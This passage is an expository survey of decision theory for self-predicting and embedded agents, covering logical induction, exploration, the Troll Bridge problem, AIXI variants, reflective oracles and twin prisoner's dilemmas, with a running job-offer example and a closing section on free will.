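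Still, Benson-Tilsen proves that something like the rule is unavoidable for a class of simple agents. For each act, these agents go through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and record the first one they can prove. If an agent could prove that it won't do an act, it could prove every payoff for that act, so it would record whichever it tried first. An agent that tries 5 first for the five-dollar bill and 0 first for the ten takes the five. One that tries the highest possible payoff first for both takes the ten, because if it could prove that it won't do an act, it would record the highest payoff for that act and do it. Benson-Tilsen shows that only this order guarantees the best result whatever the payoffs are, and an agent that uses it plays chicken even without a separate rule.

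### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

Playing chicken uses a threat to keep a program uncertain of its choice. A program may also be uncertain simply because it hasn't finished calculating. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an account of this second kind of uncertainty.

They imagine a computer whose program you know but whose output you don't. If the output depends on a coin toss you didn't see, you need to find out how the coin landed. But if the computer is working out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, you can find the answer by thinking. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this second kind of uncertainty. A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, and a true statement about a digit of π follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so it must be certain too. An ordinary probabilistic reasoner who knew her own code would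 therefore be certain of her output.

Garrabrant and colleagues' alternative, a logical inductor, assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises these probabilities as a slow process produces proofs. They interpret the probabilities as market prices for tickets like Ramsey's, which pay a dollar if a statement is true. Roughly, they require that no trader who uses a reasonably fast method and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits. For example, this implies that if nobody can quickly predict distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows.

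An inductor also learns what its own probabilities are, and it can handle sentences like the one that had no fixed point in *FixDT*. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the same theory, explains that if an inductor is given a series of sentences that each mean "my probability for this sentence is below 0.7", its probabilities for them converge on 0.7.

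An agent's output can replace such a sentence. Suppose Ada is a program that receives a long series of job offers and accepts each one exactly when her inductor's probability that she will accept is below 0.7. That probability also converges on 0.7. As with Askell's rebel, no exact figure could reliably predict what Ada does, but the inductor's figure ends up so close to 0.7 that no fast trader can profit by guessing whether it will be above or below.

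Garrabrant and colleagues admit that the theory is impractical. The algorithm is inefficient, its good properties appear only after a very long time, and it doesn't make decisions.

### Learning from occasional trials

A natural way to add decisions is to have a program use an inductor to estimate its payoff conditional on each act, then take the act with the higher estimate. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) shows that such a program may take the five every time.

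Suppose the probability that the program takes the ten has fallen to 0.001, and the market assigns the same probability to "it takes the ten and gets nothing". The probability of getting nothing, given that the program takes the ten, is then 0.001/0.001 = 1. The second outcome should have been priced at 0, so the market is off by only a tenth of a cent, but this error reduces the estimated value of taking the ten from $10 to nothing.

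Such an error can last indefinitely. In Garrabrant's example, a trader who owns most of the market's wealth keeps betting that the ten would yield nothing. These bets are void unless the program takes the ten. It never does, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bets in the next round. A commenter suggests making the market always assign each act some minimum probability. Another replies that this wouldn't be enough, because the trader loses money only if the program actually takes the ten.

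To explore, the program takes each act with a small probability ε, whatever its estimates are. Each time it takes the ten, anyone who bet that the ten yields nothing loses money. Garrabrant reports that the program then learns to take the ten in all but a fraction ε of rounds.

The program must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it could, it might treat exploratory rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about other rounds. Demski and Garrabrant suggest having the agent do something else whenever it is too sure of what it will do. *Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, links this to playing chicken through a series of rules, each a small change from the one before. Under the first rule, the program does any act that it proves it won't do. Under the second, it does any act to which it gives probability 0, and under the third, any act to which it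 gives a probability below ε. Under the fourth, it does a random act with probability ε.

An obvious problem with exploration is that an agent that makes many decisions will sooner or later try something disastrous. A deeper problem is that trying an act at random may have different consequences from choosing it. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The applicant may profit from a theft committed only as a random experiment, because the interviewer can't foresee it, but someone who steals as a matter of policy won't get the job.

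### A bridge that punishes experiments

*Troll Bridge* describes a simple case in which exploration leads an agent to the wrong conclusion. The agent gains 10 by crossing a bridge and 0 by staying on its own side. But if it crosses only to explore, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses 10.

Suppose the agent crosses to explore in 1% of rounds and otherwise takes the action with the better average so far, staying put if the averages are equal. Its estimate for crossing starts at 0. Over 1,000 rounds it crosses about ten times, always to explore, and loses 10 each time. Its estimate for crossing is now close to −10, so it still crosses only to explore.

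| | About 10 exploratory crossings | The other 990 rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays put unless exploring | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| Crosses on purpose | −100 | 9,900 | 9,800 |

The agent's data are accurate, but more data of the same kind won't help because they include no deliberate crossings. An agent with a high enough initial estimate would cross from the start, earn 10 and keep crossing. But if that estimate had little weight, bad luck could still stop the agent from crossing deliberately. With an initial estimate of 1, weighted as a single observation, one exploratory crossing at the start would lower the average to −4.5, and the agent would never cross on purpose.

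The post doesn't treat this agent's behavior as a mistake, since an agent that gets a bad result every time it tries something should stop trying it. The post focuses more on agents that reason logically. Suppose an agent takes the act with the higher expected payoff and stays put in a tie, except that a "chicken rule" makes it take any act to which it assigns probability 0. The troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10. It then rates crossing below staying put, so only the chicken rule could make it cross, and in that case the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing yields −10.

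The agent therefore never crosses, and it would refuse even if the penalty for an explosion were only a millionth of a point. A logical inductor that explores may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 points per crossing, until it finds this proof and stops.

One commenter finds the reasoning sane, since an agent that would cross only if its logic were broken had better not cross. The reply compares this to chess, where a player who dismisses a move as insane before working out where it leads might avoid good moves only because she never makes them. The reply seems right that "I'd be mad to do it" is a poor starting point for working out what an act would bring about. But the agent still needs the chicken rule to block the spurious proof about the ten dollars, and that rule is what makes the proof about the bridge possible.

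### When it matters what others expect

Garrabrant's first obstacle is that an agent can't observe the results of acts it doesn't take. Exploration is a poor remedy if the payoff depends on what others expect the agent to do. Suppose the program receives the bill it takes plus $100 times the inductor's probability that it will take the five. If it takes the five in 99% of rounds, it earns 5 + 99 = $104 in a normal round. When it explores and takes the ten, the inductor's probability is still 99%, so it earns 10 + 99 = $109. It concludes that the ten is worth $5 more and switches. The inductor's probability soon falls to 1%, and the program then earns 10 + 1 = $11 in a normal round. For the same reason, an exploring agent may learn to stop cooperating with an opponent that tries to imitate it, because its random defections earn it more.

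The second obstacle concerns things an agent has already worked out. Suppose a calculation is equally likely to give 0 or 1, and the program has computed the answer but a powerful predictor hasn't. If the answer is 1, the program gets an extra $100 provided the predictor predicts that it would have taken the five had the answer been 0. The program can't change what it would have done at 0 once the answer is 1, and taking the five when the answer is 0 earns no bonus, so it always takes the ten and never gets the $100. A program that took the five at 0 and the ten at 1 would average (5 + 110)/2 = $57.50.

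This resembles counterfactual mugging, where the agent would have liked to commit, before the coin landed, to paying. An ordinary Bayesian agent could go back to its prior and choose a policy from there. Garrabrant doesn't know how to do this with a logical inductor, because its beliefs don't come from updating a prior.

*Predictable Exploration* (2017) proposes letting others foresee the agent's experiments, so that the agent learns what happens when it does something reliably. But if the agent can also foresee the experiments, its estimates for the other acts become unreliable again. And in a prisoner's dilemma, an opponent can exploit an agent that cooperates predictably, so the agent learns not to cooperate. The post therefore suggests experimenting with policies, such as cooperating slightly more often than one expects the opponent to. An opponent who foresees this policy has a reason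 to cooperate, although a shrewd one might hold out for a more generous policy.

To keep the agent from predicting its own experiments, the post suggests choosing the policy with an inductor that has run for only a short time and carrying it out with a more advanced one. The early inductor can't foresee the experiments, although others who have thought for longer can. This may only postpone the difficulty. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* points out that the later inductor knows which acts won't happen, so it faces the same problem again. Predictable experiments also wouldn't help at the bridge, where the troll punishes every exploratory crossing whether or not anyone foresaw it.

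### Testing promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that faces a long series of decisions. Each time, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then sees the reward for that option only. It also has a collection of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. This approach avoids the question of what an untaken act would have yielded.

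The theory requires that, in the long run, the agent's estimates not exceed its actual rewards on average. It also requires that if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by taking the actions it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the resulting rewards fall short of its predictions by a total that grows without limit.

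Let the ten-dollar bill be worth 1 and the five worth 0.5. The hypothesis "take the ten and get 1" predicts correctly in every test, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. After that, the agent's estimate must be 1, and because it may not overestimate, it has to take the ten almost every time. A rival hypothesis that the ten yields nothing can't prevent this, because a low prediction is no reason to skip a test. In Garrabrant's market, by contrast, a rich trader that expects a low payoff from the ten could stop the program from ever taking it.

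Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so even one that has lost everything can eventually afford another test. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so overestimates become negligible on average.

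The theory also handles an offer designed to defeat an agent that knows its own choice. The safe option pays 0.5. The other option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option on this problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical truth and always chose the best option would contradict itself, because whichever option it chose, it would know that the other paid more. The bounded agent learns to take the safe option because the hypothesis that predicts a payoff of 0.5 for it is always correct. The agent can learn this without knowing that the other option would have paid 1.

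These agents can randomise, but the theory doesn't require them to. Oesterheld and colleagues object to theories that require agents to minimise regret, the amount by which they fall short of the best available option. Suppose one option pays 0.25 plus half the probability that the agent takes it, and a second option pays the same amount plus another quarter of that probability. An agent that always takes the first option earns 0.75 when the second would have paid 1, so its regret is 0.25. An agent that always takes the second option earns only 0.25 but has no regret, because the first would also have paid 0.25.

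In Newcomb's problem, where the box that may hold a million dollars is closed, these agents learn to leave the $1,000. Two of them can also learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, although the theory allows many other outcomes. The outcome at the bridge is harder to judge because it depends on whether the troll treats following the highest bidder as exploration. If it does, even a correct promise of a safe crossing would fail when tested.

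The theory's main limitation is that it guarantees good choices only in the long run, so it offers little help to someone like Ada, who has to answer one offer by Friday. It also requires the agent to do more computing than its hypotheses. Otherwise a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different one and predict the maximum reward for it, and the agent would never test that hypothesis.

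### Uncertainty by design

In the comments on *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, one reader calls exploration a hack and argues that a good theory should need only the uncertainty of someone who hasn't finished thinking and might still find a good argument for any option. Another asks why programs that learn which of several slot machines pays best nearly always explore. The first reader replies that those programs gain information for later rounds, whereas exploring in a single decision only makes the comparison between options well defined.

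This distinction seems right for Ada. Suppose she had a 1% chance of doing the opposite of whatever she decided. After deciding to accept, she would still have a 1% doubt that she would do so, and more deliberation wouldn't remove it. In Hansson's terms this doubt is epistemic, and it is separate from her indecision earlier in the week. The chicken rule doesn't reproduce her indecision either, because the program's formal system still can't prove what the program will do when it has compared its options and is about to act.

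A logical inductor's uncertainty is more like Ada's, because it comes from unfinished reasoning and more reasoning can remove it. When a program finishes calculating its own output, it removes this uncertainty and also makes its decision. But an observer running the same inductor would have the same probabilities and could remove the uncertainty in the same way without deciding anything. The resemblance to Ada may also end before the program decides, because inductors learn to predict the results of calculations long before the calculations finish. The program may therefore be nearly certain of its act while it is still comparing its options. Its estimates for the other acts are then least reliable, which is the problem that exploration addresses.

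Oesterheld and colleagues' agents don't have this problem, because they estimate rewards and don't need credences about their own acts. Meulemans and colleagues' agents predict their own acts along with the rest of the world, so they need another safeguard, such as a prior that never gives an act probability zero.

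## Agents that predict their own actions along with the world

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI sends actions to an environment and receives percepts, each made up of an observation and a reward. It aims to collect as much reward as it can over time. It starts with a prior over all the environments a program could generate, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. As percepts come in, it shifts weight towards the environments that predicted them.

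AIXI, by contrast, doesn't predict its own actions. It works out which percepts might follow each action, the best action after each of those percepts, and so on into the future, then takes the first action of the best plan. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, like Demski and Garrabrant's Alexei, because nothing that happens in the game can change how the player chooses. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, applies to AIXI Levi's slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction.

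This can go wrong when something in the world does interfere with the agent's choices. In an example that Wyeth credits to Samuel Alexander, a robot is cleaning up after a nuclear disaster, and radiation in some rooms flips bits in its circuits, making it misbehave. If the robot reasoned like AIXI, it would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. Wyeth calls such interference action corruption. To learn from it, the robot would have to treat its own behaviour as something it can predict.

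### Learning a model of oneself

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its environment. It has one set of hypotheses about its environment, which it updates on percepts, and another about its own policy, which it updates on its past actions. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities for actions, for every possible history. For each action it could take now, Self-AIXI estimates the value of taking it and then behaving as it predicts it will. It takes the action with the highest value.

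An agent that looks one step beyond its own predicted behaviour makes choices that are, by its own estimates, at least as good as those its self-model predicts. As the self-model learns to predict these better choices, looking one step beyond it amounts to looking two steps ahead, then three, and so on. Successful game-playing programs such as MuZero are also trained to predict the moves their own search would select. In Catt and colleagues' small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

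They also proved that, under two assumptions, Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI. The first is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers possible, but they gave no universal set of policies for which this holds. The second is that an unusual action doesn't leave the agent much further from optimal performance than its usual actions would. They conjectured that this second assumption holds except in exotic cases.

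Wyeth and Hutter consider a more direct change, joint AIXI, which uses a single predictor for the whole sequence of actions and percepts. They show that such a predictor can fail even in a trivial environment where the reward is always the bit the agent has just sent. For some sequences of actions, the predictor's confidence in the correct reward does not converge to 1, although a person would soon see the pattern.

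No program can generate these troublesome sequences, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one. They assume it would, because AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything in its prior, so the prior contains no description of the agent. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities so that they always add to 1 prevents the failure in deterministic environments, but probably not in random ones.

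### One set of beliefs about agent and world

The embedded Bayesian agents of Meulemans and colleagues also use a single predictor. Each of their hypotheses is a "universe" that gives probabilities for both the agent's actions and its observations. When the agent acts, it learns something about which universe it is in, and this can change what it expects from the rest of the world.

Suppose Ada has two such hypotheses about herself and the founders of the new team. In universe A, she trained with the founders and shares their good judgement, which makes her more likely to accept and the team more likely to thrive. In universe B, she and the founders have nothing in common.

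| | Weight | Ada accepts | The team would thrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universe A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Universe B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Her act credence for accepting is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. If she accepts, the weight of universe A rises to 0.5 × 0.8/0.7 = 4/7, and the probability that the team would thrive becomes 4/7 × 0.75 + 3/7 × 0.4 = 0.6. If she declines, the weight of A falls to 1/3 and the probability is about 0.52. Her choice does not affect the team in either universe. Self-AIXI would keep its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the team, so with the same starting weights it would put the probability at 0.575 whether it accepted or declined.

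Let h be the history so far and a an action. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

Q(h, a) = the average of (1 − γ) × r + γ × V over the percepts that might follow a

Here r is the reward in the percept and V is how well the agent expects to do from then on. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. The probabilities of the percepts are conditional on a, as evidential decision theory requires. The agent calculates V by assuming that its later actions follow its self-model.

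This agent plans one step ahead. Meulemans and colleagues also describe an agent that plans all its future actions. Like AIXI, it plans using the best later actions instead of the ones a self-model predicts, and they call the resulting policy an embedded best response. Intermediate agents plan a fixed number of steps and use the self-model to predict their actions after that.

The conditional probabilities are undefined for an action the agent is certain it won't take, the same difficulty that arose for programs reasoning about their own code. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the prior gives every finite history a positive probability. A prior meets this requirement if it includes one universe in which everything happens at random.

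### How a prior can include its owner

An agent can learn to predict its universe if its prior has a grain of truth, which means it gives positive probability to how the world, including the agent, actually works. A standard theorem then guarantees that the agent's predictions converge on the true probabilities, even if the future doesn't resemble the past, for instance because other agents are still learning. Ada's prior would lack a grain of truth if, for example, it contained only universes in which she decides by habit, when she actually compares her options. She might then never learn to predict herself.

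This condition is hard to meet when agents predict one another. Suppose Ada considers a list of policies that Ben might follow and works out her best policy given that list. Her policy may not be on Ben's list for her. If Ben adds it, his own best policy may change to one that isn't on Ada's list. If she adds that, her best policy may change again. An agent with a prior about itself has a similar problem, because its policy depends on its prior, and so the universe it is trying to predict does too.

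The solution uses an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which Benja Fallenstein and colleagues described in 2015. An oracle can answer questions about programs even when no program could answer those questions in general, and a reflective oracle can do this for programs that may consult the oracle itself. Each question is whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than some number p.

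Meulemans and colleagues work through the obvious problem case, a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts, as D did in the diagonal argument. The program asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong, but the oracle may answer at random when the true probability equals the threshold in the question, here one half. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and the oracle has made no mistake. Like the 50% forecast for Askell's rebel, this is accurate but doesn't help anyone guess what the program will do.

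With such an oracle, an agent can be one of the programs in its own prior. The construction goes roughly as follows.

1. List all the programs that can consult the oracle, and give each a positive weight. Each describes a possible universe.
2. A program with access to the oracle can find the probability of any next symbol in any of these universes as precisely as it likes. It asks whether the probability is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. It can therefore also work with the weighted average of all the universes, which is the agent's predictor.
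3. To compare two actions with values x and y between 0 and 1, write a program that outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + (x − y)/2. Ask the oracle whether that probability is greater than one half. The answer is yes if x is higher and no if y is higher. If they are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and the agent can take either action.
4. The agent is now a program that consults the oracle. Combined with an environment of the same kind, it forms a universe that was already on the list, so the prior gives it positive weight.

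Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein used this method for dualistic agents in 2016, and Meulemans and colleagues extend it to embedded ones. If a program may run forever without answering, the oracle can arbitrarily assign the missing probability to the answer 0 or 1. Meulemans and colleagues offer another oracle that leaves the missing probability out, but its users must all share one prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

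No computer can implement a reflective oracle, though for some of these oracles a program can make guesses that eventually settle on the right answers. Wyeth considers reflective oracles a reasonable model of agents that reason about others no more intelligent than themselves, but not a realistic model of computing. They show that an agent can have beliefs about everything, including its own choices, without contradiction.

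Reflective oracles also make the choice between one set of beliefs and two matter less than it seems. Wyeth shows that when both agents can use a reflective oracle, the joint predictor and Self-AIXI's pair of predictors each give the other's probabilities at least some fixed weight. An agent with either kind of beliefs can learn whether it is part of its world.

### Sink or swim

An agent that predicts its own later actions may not trust itself to carry out a good plan. Wyeth illustrates this with an example suggested by a researcher who writes as Diffractor. An agent wants to get from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer and could swim across, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown.

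Suppose staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island 1 and drowning 0. An agent that plans its whole course compares 0.5 for staying with 1 for jumping and then swimming, so it jumps. An agent that plans one step ahead has to predict what it will do in the water. If its credence that it will swim is 0.4, jumping is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, so it stays. But it would have swum if it had jumped, because once in the water it would have compared 1 for swimming with 0 for drowning.

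Now suppose the agent has a fault that makes it sink 60% of the time, whatever it decides. The agent that predicts itself is right to stay. The planner still expects to get 1 by jumping, but it averages only 0.4.

| | It would swim | A fault makes it sink 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts itself (0.4 that it will swim) | Stays, gets 0.5 | Stays, gets 0.5 |
| Plans its whole course | Jumps, gets 1 | Jumps, gets 0.4 on average |

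The agent that predicts itself behaves the same way in both columns and sees the same things afterwards. Since it never jumps, it gets no evidence about what it would do in the water. Its 0.4 could be an accurate report of a fault or a groundless doubt, and it may never learn on the island which it is. Hansson's gym member also had to decide whether to treat her future visits as under her control or to predict them. Ada has a version of this problem if she must put up with the commute for a second winter to make the job worth taking.

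If the healthy swimmer plans two steps ahead, it chooses both to jump and to swim. But on a longer crossing, with more moments at which it could give up, two steps would not be enough. Meulemans and colleagues prove that no fixed number of steps is always enough. For any number of steps, there is an environment and a version of the simplicity prior for which the agent never comes to act as well as its own beliefs allow, even though its prior has a grain of truth. The result also applies to Self-AIXI, so it disproves Catt and colleagues' conjecture.

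Meulemans and colleagues show that the agent approaches the policy that is best by its own beliefs if it plans further and further ahead. But it then relies less and less on its self-model for the near future. In a case like the one in the right-hand column, it would eventually make the planner's mistake.

An agent can learn about a fault if the fault gives it enough experience. Wyeth considers faults that always leave at least some fixed chance of each action, whatever the agent intends. If a program with access to the oracle can describe the agent, its environment and the fault, the one-step agent's estimates become accurate and it eventually makes nearly the best choices available. Wyeth notes that this assumption about faults builds in exploration, because the fault makes the agent try every action even if it wouldn't choose to. The radiation would let the robot learn which rooms to avoid,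 if it survived long enough.

Wyeth's agent doesn't try to compensate for a fault. If a fault always swapped two actions, the agent would select the one it wanted to perform, without allowing for the swap. This seems acceptable if a decision theory's task is to identify the best act for an agent who controls what she does.

### When self-trust isn't enough

A natural remedy for the swimmer is to make it confident that it will keep choosing well. Wyeth tried to prove that this works. The theorem was meant to show that an agent would do nearly as well as possible if it put nearly all its weight on the hypothesis that it is in its actual environment and will keep choosing by its actual rule.

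Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. Suppose the swimmer assigns 99% probability to the hypothesis that it is healthy and chooses by its usual rule, and this hypothesis predicts that it will stay. It assigns the other 1% to a fault that would make it jump and then sink. Jumping would rule out the first hypothesis and leave only the fault, so the swimmer values jumping at 0. It therefore stays, as the first hypothesis predicted, and gets 0.5 when it could have had 1, even though its beliefs about itself are almost perfectly accurate.

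Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated, but thinks a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle might repair it. Meulemans and colleagues published a positive result four months later, but it relies on growing plans instead of self-trust, so it doesn't fill this gap.

This case is closely related to the five-and-ten problem, in which a program takes a $5 bill instead of a $10 bill because of what it believes about taking the $10, which it never does. A reflective oracle lets an agent have correct beliefs about its own actions, but those beliefs can still mislead it about its other options.

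### Playing against a copy

Joint prediction has a clearer advantage when an agent meets others like itself. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Meulemans and colleagues use these rewards, with the agent's own first:

| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| The agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

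As with the psychological twins, an agent defects if it treats the copy's choice as unrelated to its own, and both get 1. If it counts its own choice as evidence of the copy's, it cooperates and both get 2.

Cooperating can be the agent's better choice even if it isn't certain that it faces a copy. Let q be its probability that the other agent will cooperate if it cooperates itself, and s the probability that the other will cooperate if it defects. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 2q, and defecting has an expected payoff of 3s + (1 − s) = 1 + 2s. So the agent should cooperate whenever q exceeds s by more than one half.

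Meulemans and colleagues apply this to two identical agents that play repeatedly, care only about the current round and don't know that they are identical. Each agent initially assigns probability α to the other being a copy of itself. If the other isn't a copy, the agent assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same prior. When α is 0.2, q exceeds s by only 0.2 in the first round, so both agents defect.

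But two independent policies would match less reliably than two copies, so each round in which the agents act alike is evidence that they are copies. Let m be the prior probability that a policy from the prior would have defected in every round so far against an opponent who did too. The probability that the other is a copy is then α/(α + (1 − α)m). The following values of m are only for illustration:

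| Rounds of mutual defection | m | Probability that the other is a copy | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 | Cooperate |

After the third round, both switch to cooperation and stay with it. If the prior gave policies that always defect enough weight to keep m from ever falling below 0.25, both would defect forever. Whether the agents end up cooperating therefore depends on their prior.

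Meulemans and colleagues defend a high α on grounds of simplicity. A program for a universe with two copies of an agent needs to describe the agent only once, so it is about half as long as one for a universe with two different agents of similar complexity. They prove that a prior favouring short programs always links the agent's policy to its environment to some degree, whichever programming language one uses to measure length. But the strength of the link depends on the language, so the proof doesn't guarantee that any particular pair of agents will cooperate.

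The gain also depends on the evidential rule. In each universe the agent considers, the two players choose independently in each round. Their choices are connected only through the agent's beliefs about which universe it is in, so a causal decision theorist with the same beliefs would still defect.

A dualistic agent can also learn to cooperate if it takes seriously the hypothesis that its environment copies its actions. It then believes that its cooperation causes the other player to cooperate. This belief is false because the other player is a separate agent, but the predictions it leads to are all correct.

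### Where repeated play leads

Meulemans and colleagues generalise the example with what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy is the best by its own beliefs, and those beliefs assign the correct probabilities to everything that actually happens. The approximate version allows the beliefs to be off by a small amount ε. They prove that agents eventually reach it, for any ε above zero and with probability greater than 1 − ε, on these assumptions:

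- The same game repeats forever, and every agent sees all the past actions and knows its own rewards.
- Every agent's prior has a grain of truth, so it gives positive weight to the true universe with all the agents in it.
- Every agent's prior has a grain of uncertainty.
- Every agent plans its whole course.

The last assumption means that the agents ignore their self-models when they plan, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that stays on the island out of self-doubt. Their beliefs about themselves still affect what they do, because each action changes what they believe about the others.

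The equilibrium is a weak condition because it requires beliefs to be right only about what actually happens. Outside these repeated games, an agent may not know its rewards in advance. Meulemans and colleagues show that any combination of deterministic policies is then an equilibrium for some set of beliefs, so the condition excludes almost nothing. For example, Ada could turn down every job she is offered because she is sure that accepting one would be a disaster, and nothing that happened to her would prove her wrong.

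A stricter version, the embedded equilibrium, requires everyone to agree on how to judge an act that nobody performs. If all the agents in the repeated game have the same prior, their play ends up close to one of these equilibria. An embedded equilibrium differs from Aumann's correlated equilibrium in what a player assumes when she considers departing from her part. With the recruiter's cards, Ada assumes that Ben will follow his advice whether or not she follows hers. In an embedded equilibrium, her departure may be a sign that Ben would depart too, so twins can cooperate there but not in a correlated equilibrium.

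### Models that predict actions and observations together

Meulemans and colleagues think their theory is relevant to AI agents built on foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad collections of data. Such an agent processes its actions and observations as one sequence and can predict either. The researchers call embedded Bayesian agents an idealised "model organism" for these systems. They chose the evidential rule partly because foundation models estimate what follows given what came before and can't easily estimate the effect of an intervention.

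They also point out that many AI agents are instances of the same base model, so the reasoning about twins could apply to them. They criticise the usual way of training such agents with rewards, which uses the predictive model only as a starting point for the policy and then reinforces what worked in the past. Their agents instead use predictions of a changing future to decide what to do.

Trained networks of this kind and the agents in the theory both predict actions and observations together, but the theorems assume exact Bayesian updating and a prior that contains the true universe, and training a network guarantees neither. Experiments are needed to determine whether two copies of a trained model would cooperate for the reasons in the theory.

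### The probability of the action about to be chosen

In the table of universes, Ada's act credence was 0.7. As in Jeffrey's theory, it cancels out when she compares accepting with declining, so any nonzero value would lead to the same choice.

But the two figures that make up the 0.7 are useful. Accepting is evidence about the team only because she is more likely to accept in one universe than in the other. If she gave up all credences about her present act, as Spohn and Levi recommend, she would lose this evidence, and the twins would lose their reason to cooperate.

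The 0.7 is a forecast based on her prior and her history. Her friend would reach the same number with the same prior and information. If her prior has a grain of truth, the forecast becomes more accurate as she makes more decisions. Unless its options are tied, an agent with long experience will be almost certain what it will do before it compares them, and it will still compare them. This resembles Hieronymi's happy cases, except that the agent is certain because of its record and not because it already sees the reasons.

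Meulemans and colleagues describe these agents as acting as if their choices decided which universe they live in. The agent rates each action by how good a universe it would expect to be in if it took that action, and takes the action with the highest rating. Wyeth asks what would happen if an agent read its own source code and became nearly certain of its choice. Its predictor never assigns a probability of exactly zero to a finite history, so the calculation is still defined. How well the agent would judge the actions it had almost ruled out is an open problem.

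An agent's credence about an action matters more before the time comes to choose it. On the island, the swimmer's credence of 0.4 determines whether it jumps. If someone pushed it into the water, it would compare swimming with sinking and choose to swim, without using the 0.4. The one-step agent therefore follows a rule that Levi could almost accept. It uses its credences about later choices to make the present one, but its credence about the present choice doesn't affect how it ranks its options.

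These agents also have no period of indecision, because they can compute without limit. The model includes their forecast before they compare their options and their action afterwards, but the comparison itself takes no time. Ada has until Friday, and for most of that time she has started comparing her options but not finished.

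## Open options in a determined body

Ada's brain and body obey the laws of physics while she compares accepting with declining. Suppose those laws are deterministic and she is going to accept. The complete physical state of Ada and her surroundings on Thursday then rules out any other answer on Friday, and it is hard to see why decision theory should still include a row for declining in her decision table. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* raises the same difficulty about a program in a deterministic virtual world. The program will select only one action, so it is unclear what "would happen" if it selected another.

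### One state of mind, many arrangements of particles

Christian List's *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* traces the difficulty to a confusion between levels of description. A full physical description of Ada covers every particle in her. A description of her as an agent covers her beliefs, desires and options, and many different arrangements of particles would fit it. List therefore groups together all the physical states that realise the same agent-level state. Ada's agent-level state can't change unless her physical state does, but many small physical changes leave it the same.

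Four physical histories are enough to show the effect of this grouping:

| History | Physical state on Thursday | Agent-level state on Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p1 | Ada has the offer and is undecided | She accepts |
| 2 | p2 | Ada has the offer and is undecided | She declines |
| 3 | p3 | The firm has withdrawn its offer | She stays in her job |
| 4 | p4 | Ada is unconscious in hospital | She gives no answer |

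Each physical state has one continuation, so the system is deterministic at the physical level. But histories 1 and 2 share an agent-level state with two continuations, so the description of Ada as an agent doesn't determine which will follow. If her actual history is history 1, declining is physically impossible for her but, in List's term, agentially possible. In histories 3 and 4 she has no choice at either level.

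List means this literally. His earlier paper *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* defends the possibility of doing otherwise itself, not only the weaker claim that Ada would have declined if she had wanted something different.

Grouping can also remove openness. Suppose p1 had two physically possible continuations that differed only in the position of a few air molecules, and Ada accepted in both. Her answer would not be open, even though the physics would be indeterministic. So even if quantum mechanics involves real chance, that wouldn't by itself give anyone options.

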